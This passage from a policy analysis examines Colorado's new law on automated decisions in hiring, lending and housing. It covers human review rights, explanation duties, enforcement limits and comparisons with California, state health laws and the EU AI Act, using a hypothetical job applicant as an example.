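| Deadline for the review | None | 10 days to acknowledge the request, 45 to complete the review |
| Remedy | Correction and reconsideration | Also a pause in the adverse outcome, where possible, while data is corrected |
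| Enforcement | Attorney general only | No change |

The statute's requirements for a reviewer are close to what the experiments suggest is necessary. The reviewer must have training, consider the evidence, and know the software's purpose, its main limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the factors that produced the result. She must not "default to the system output". The developer must give the employer instructions for such a review and disclose the software's known limitations, but it can withhold trade secrets.

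The statute does not address how much time the reviewer has. Even a trained reviewer with full authority will probably accept most of the original decisions if she has 200 files to finish by Friday. It is also hard to tell from her decisions alone whether she is deferring to the software. The October draft bars decision-making software from conducting the review, but neither the statute nor Mondaq's summary of the draft specifies whether the reviewer should form her own view before seeing the score, though the prison-assessment experiments suggest that she should.

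An employer could meet the duty to give reasons without telling an applicant why she ranked low. Its letter could describe the decision and the software's role by saying that software ranked the applications, that a manager interviewed the highest-ranked candidates and that she was not among them. The August proposal expressly required the "principal reasons" for the result. Mondaq reports that the October draft dropped this as a separate requirement but kept the phrase in several examples. National Law Review's summary of the same draft still lists principal reasons as a required part of a rejection notice. Since these two summaries written for businesses differ on this, employers' letters probably will too.

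People who are refused a loan are better off, because federal law already entitles them to specific reasons for the refusal. A lender can also use its federal notice to satisfy the Colorado act if the notice contains everything the state requires.

### Reviews that a company may refuse

The statute grants a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" and does not define the phrase. Under the October draft, whether a review is commercially reasonable would depend on several factors, none of them decisive alone: the harm to the person, whether that harm can be reversed, how useful the available evidence is, the company's size, whether it has qualified reviewers, and the cost of the review.

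The draft presumes that a review is reasonable when a decision causes a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as food, shelter or required medical care. A company could rebut this presumption by showing that a review is impossible or could not change the outcome. Most rejected job applicants would probably not benefit from the presumption, since they can apply elsewhere. The statute exempts most of the organisations that deny medical care, even though patients denied care seem to be the obvious beneficiaries.

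Under the adopted rules, a company that refuses a review on these grounds must support its decision with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). An employer that says it receives too many applications would need to support this with figures, such as the number of requests and the time each review takes. However, the applicant may never see these figures and cannot contest them in court under this act.

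### What the 2024 act would have required

The new law replaced one that Colorado passed in 2024 but never put into effect. The earlier act required organisations using high-risk AI to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, as Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* explains. The new law drops the earlier act's requirements for impact assessments, a risk management policy and reports to the attorney general, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026).

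The 2024 act also entitled people to the principal reasons for an adverse decision and to an appeal, with human review unless this was technically infeasible. That exception was narrower than the new one, because a company can nearly always have a person read a file, even if it is expensive.

According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Colorado changed course after growing concern about overregulation, which also showed in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. The new law relies mainly on safeguards that people have to use themselves. Its drawback is that reviews correct few errors when few people ask for them, as the earlier arithmetic on wrongful denials showed. Impact assessments can be superficial, but requiring them would at least have made companies look for problems before anyone complained.

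Discrimination law still applies. Under the new act, developers and the companies using their software can both be liable for unlawful discrimination, in proportion to their fault, and contracts that shift this liability to the other party are void. An applicant who suspects discrimination still needs evidence, and a letter describing the software's role may contain little.

### One enforcer and a pending lawsuit

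Only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties on notice, explanation and review. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must normally give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement ends at the start of 2030. The act does not specify that fixing a violation includes reopening the cases of people already affected, so a company might correct its form letter without sending the new version to earlier applicants.

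The Colorado General Assembly appropriated $46,190 for the first year, assuming the attorney general's department would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law covering employers, landlords and lenders across the state. If the department waits for complaints, as New York City's did, it may hear of few violations. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year on the actions he has filed and the opportunities he has offered to fix violations. But this requirement expires with the grace period, so there may be only two reports.

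Enforcement could also start late. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and an order of 27 April 2026 blocked its enforcement. The case continued after the legislature replaced the act. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask for an injunction against the new act. If it does, the attorney general cannot enforce the new act until 14 days after the court rules. If the ruling takes six months, companies' legal duties will begin in January, but nobody will be able to enforce them until the summer.

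### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, California's privacy rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027 but have a very different threshold. They apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law. They also focus on software that replaces human decision-making, so they may not cover a decision by a recruiter who weighs a score with other evidence. The National Law Review explains that businesses must give notice before or when they collect the data, and that the notice must state the specific purpose of using the software.

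The rules give people a right to opt out of automated decisions, but a business can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. In the hiring experiment, job seekers valued the two safeguards about equally. Employers will probably prefer appeals, because they need to review only the rejected applicants who request it. Appeals also benefit applicants, who can see the result before deciding whether they need a human reviewer. An opt-out is more useful to people who already know the software will assess them wrongly, such as an applicant whose speech disability affects a recorded interview.

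### Laws that require a clinician to deny care

Some states regulate who may deny medical care. California's Senate Bill 1120, passed in 2024, lets insurers use software to help review requests, but only a physician or another competent licensed health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. The software may not base its result solely on data about a group of patients, which addresses the worry about being treated as an average case. A program that only compared a patient with similar people would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

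A rule about who must decide does little to ensure that the person decides carefully. UnitedHealth's use of medical directors, as the company describes it, would meet the basic requirement, and the batch denials alleged in the Cigna lawsuit might too. Arizona's House Bill 2175 is better on this point because it requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source. As in hiring, an inspector could look for evidence of this in logs of how long each file was open.

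These laws may not apply to the patients in the UnitedHealth case, because federal law overrides most state law on private Medicare plans. Patients in those plans do have review deadlines and an outside reviewer, neither of which Colorado's act provides for job applicants.

### Oversight and explanation in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes most software for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

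Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems, if the decision significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, whereas Colorado's statute requires only a description of the decision and the software's role. Article 86 does not give people a right to have the decision reconsidered. They have to rely on EU data protection law for that, and it offers human intervention only for decisions based solely on automated processing.

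EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay parts of the AI Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as hiring and credit. Until then, there will be no evidence of how well oversight under these rules works.

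### Following one applicant through a review

Suppose Ruth applies for a payroll job in Denver. Software ranks 400 applicants, and the manager interviews the top 15. Ruth ranks 160th and gets a rejection on 1 February 2027. The software misread her CV and recorded that her last job ended in 2021 instead of 2025. It also gave her no credit for four years as treasurer of a housing cooperative, where she ran the payroll for nine staff.

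Unless Ruth knows that software was involved, she will assume the manager read her CV. The employer posted a link beside the application form, which satisfies the act, and it has until 3 March to send her an explanation. So far, the law helps her if she reads the letter and the employer admits that the software influenced the decision.

Next she needs specific reasons. If the letter mentions only the ranking, she has no reason to suspect the date, but she will see the mistake at once if it gives "a gap in employment since 2021" as a reason. The statute does not clearly require that detail, so whether she gets it depends on the final rules and how the employer reads them.

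If Ruth isn't given a specific reason, she can find the mistake only by looking at the data. The additional information described in the statute covers the types, categories and sources of personal data, and "employment history, from your CV" would not help her. Her right to request and correct personal data is more useful here. Seyfarth, a law firm, reports that under the August proposal she could also get her scores and rankings, presented clearly enough for her to decide whether to seek a correction or a review.

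The employer must then correct the date. But the statute expressly does not require it to correct a score or prediction, and contains no requirement to run the ranking again. Correcting the date but not the ranking would not help Ruth. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some commenters at the October hearing asked for more flexibility about re-running decisions after a correction.

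Ruth's work for the cooperative raises a different problem, because none of the data is wrong. She needs to send a letter from the cooperative and have someone weigh it. The statute requires the reviewer to consider available relevant evidence, but does not say that Ruth may supply more. An employer could reasonably treat her letter as available once she has sent it, but a less generous one could look only at the original application. The statute should have settled this, because an appeal can depend heavily on new evidence.

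The reviewer needs to be competent, independent and able to reverse the decision. The statute requires the reviewer to have authority and training but lets the employer designate anyone, apparently including the manager who rejected Ruth. The August proposal would have required, where feasible, a reviewer who was independent of the original decision-maker and not their subordinate. The October draft also allows an outside reviewer if the employer cannot influence individual decisions. An outside reviewer could suit a small company with one hiring manager but may know less about the job.

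Even if everyone follows the rules, a review will probably come too late to help Ruth. The October draft allows 45 days to answer a request for personal data and another 45 to complete a review. If she asks for her data on 3 March and waits for it before requesting a review, the employer may take until 17 April to answer and until 1 June to complete the review. By then someone else will have been doing the job for weeks. She could send both requests on 3 March and have an answer by 17 April, but she would have to ask for a review before she knew what was wrong. By comparison, Medicare insurers have 72 hours to decide an urgent appeal.

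The draft would pause an adverse outcome, where possible, while the employer corrects the data. Pausing a dismissal or an eviction makes sense, but an employer with a payroll job to fill will say that it can't wait. The statute does not specify a remedy for Ruth if the reviewer agrees that she deserved an interview but the job no longer exists. An interview for the next similar vacancy would be a modest remedy that the employer could manage.

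Ruth also needs written reasons for the result of the review. The draft requires a response within the deadline, but the statute does not say what the response must contain. She could not tell from a reply like "We have reconsidered your application and our decision stands" whether anyone had read the cooperative's letter. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, raises this in a comment on the rules, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill proposes reasons specific to the decision and a record of what the reviewer considered. Such a record would add little to the cost, because the act requires companies to keep records for three years to show that they complied.

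Finally, if the software misread a date on Ruth's CV, it probably misread dates on others. If it misread 20 of the 400 applications, correcting only hers leaves 19 people with the same problem and no apparent reason to complain. The act requires developers to tell employers about known limitations, but it does not require an employer to report a fault it finds, search for similar cases or test the software again. A simple rule could require a company to check other cases when a review reveals a fault that could affect them, and to reopen those where the fault changed the result.

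### Objections from business and the replies

The lobby groups that commented on the rules object mainly to how many decisions the rules cover. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued in July that the act should not apply when a person reviews the software's output, exercises independent judgement and can override the software, even if she often agrees with it. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, wanted to limit the law to fully automated decisions and pointed out that federal law already regulates lending heavily.

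The Chamber is right that a reviewer's frequent agreement with the system does not prove the review is meaningless. But the European Commission's experiment with HR and banking professionals showed that the ability to override the system is also weak evidence of a meaningful review. AFSA's proposal would also make an applicant's rights depend on how the employer describes its process, and the UK regulator found that many employers described theirs wrongly.

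The presumption in the adopted rules seems a fair compromise because a company can rebut it by showing that its people really make the decisions. It may still apply to some companies whose people do. At the hearing, commenters asked what evidence would be enough when the software and an independent reviewer reach the same result. Examples of successful rebuttals would help them more than a longer list of factors.

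CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned that human review could become a "procedural formality" if routine operations or minor price differences triggered it. This is a real risk because reviewers with too many trivial cases have less time for serious ones. The statute already partly addresses it by excluding routine scheduling and customer service, and by covering price differences only where they are likely to limit someone's access to the service or fundamentally alter it.

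Cost is the stronger objection. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the Department of Law published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. He asks for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, a grace period, or staged deadlines. The department answered earlier requests of this kind by saying it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw correctly notes that this statement is not binding, although the 60-day period for fixing violations already protects companies that make honest mistakes.

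The case of Ruth's employer, which rejected 385 of 400 applicants, shows why it would be useful to estimate how many will ask for a review. If one in ten of those rejected asks and each review takes half an hour, the reviews will take about 19 hours. If one in three asks, they will take about 64 hours, roughly twice as long as spending five minutes on each of the 400 applications. Nobody knows which share is closer to the truth, because the law has not yet taken effect and employers publish no figures on similar requests.

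Consumer groups pressed for more protection. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and its allies commented in July on the meaning of "materially influence". In October, EPIC called for stronger rules and testified at the hearing, where consumer advocates also warned against changes that would weaken people's rights.

Giving applicants better reasons could reduce the cost of reviews. An employer could ask each applicant to name a mistake or send new information, and spend half an hour reviewing only the cases of those who do. Ruth could easily do this if her letter mentioned a gap since 2021, but not if it mentioned only her ranking. The employer would then have to choose between reviewing everyone who asks and turning away people like her. Companies that want fewer reviews therefore have a good reason to support the "principal reasons" requirement that the October draft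 weakened.
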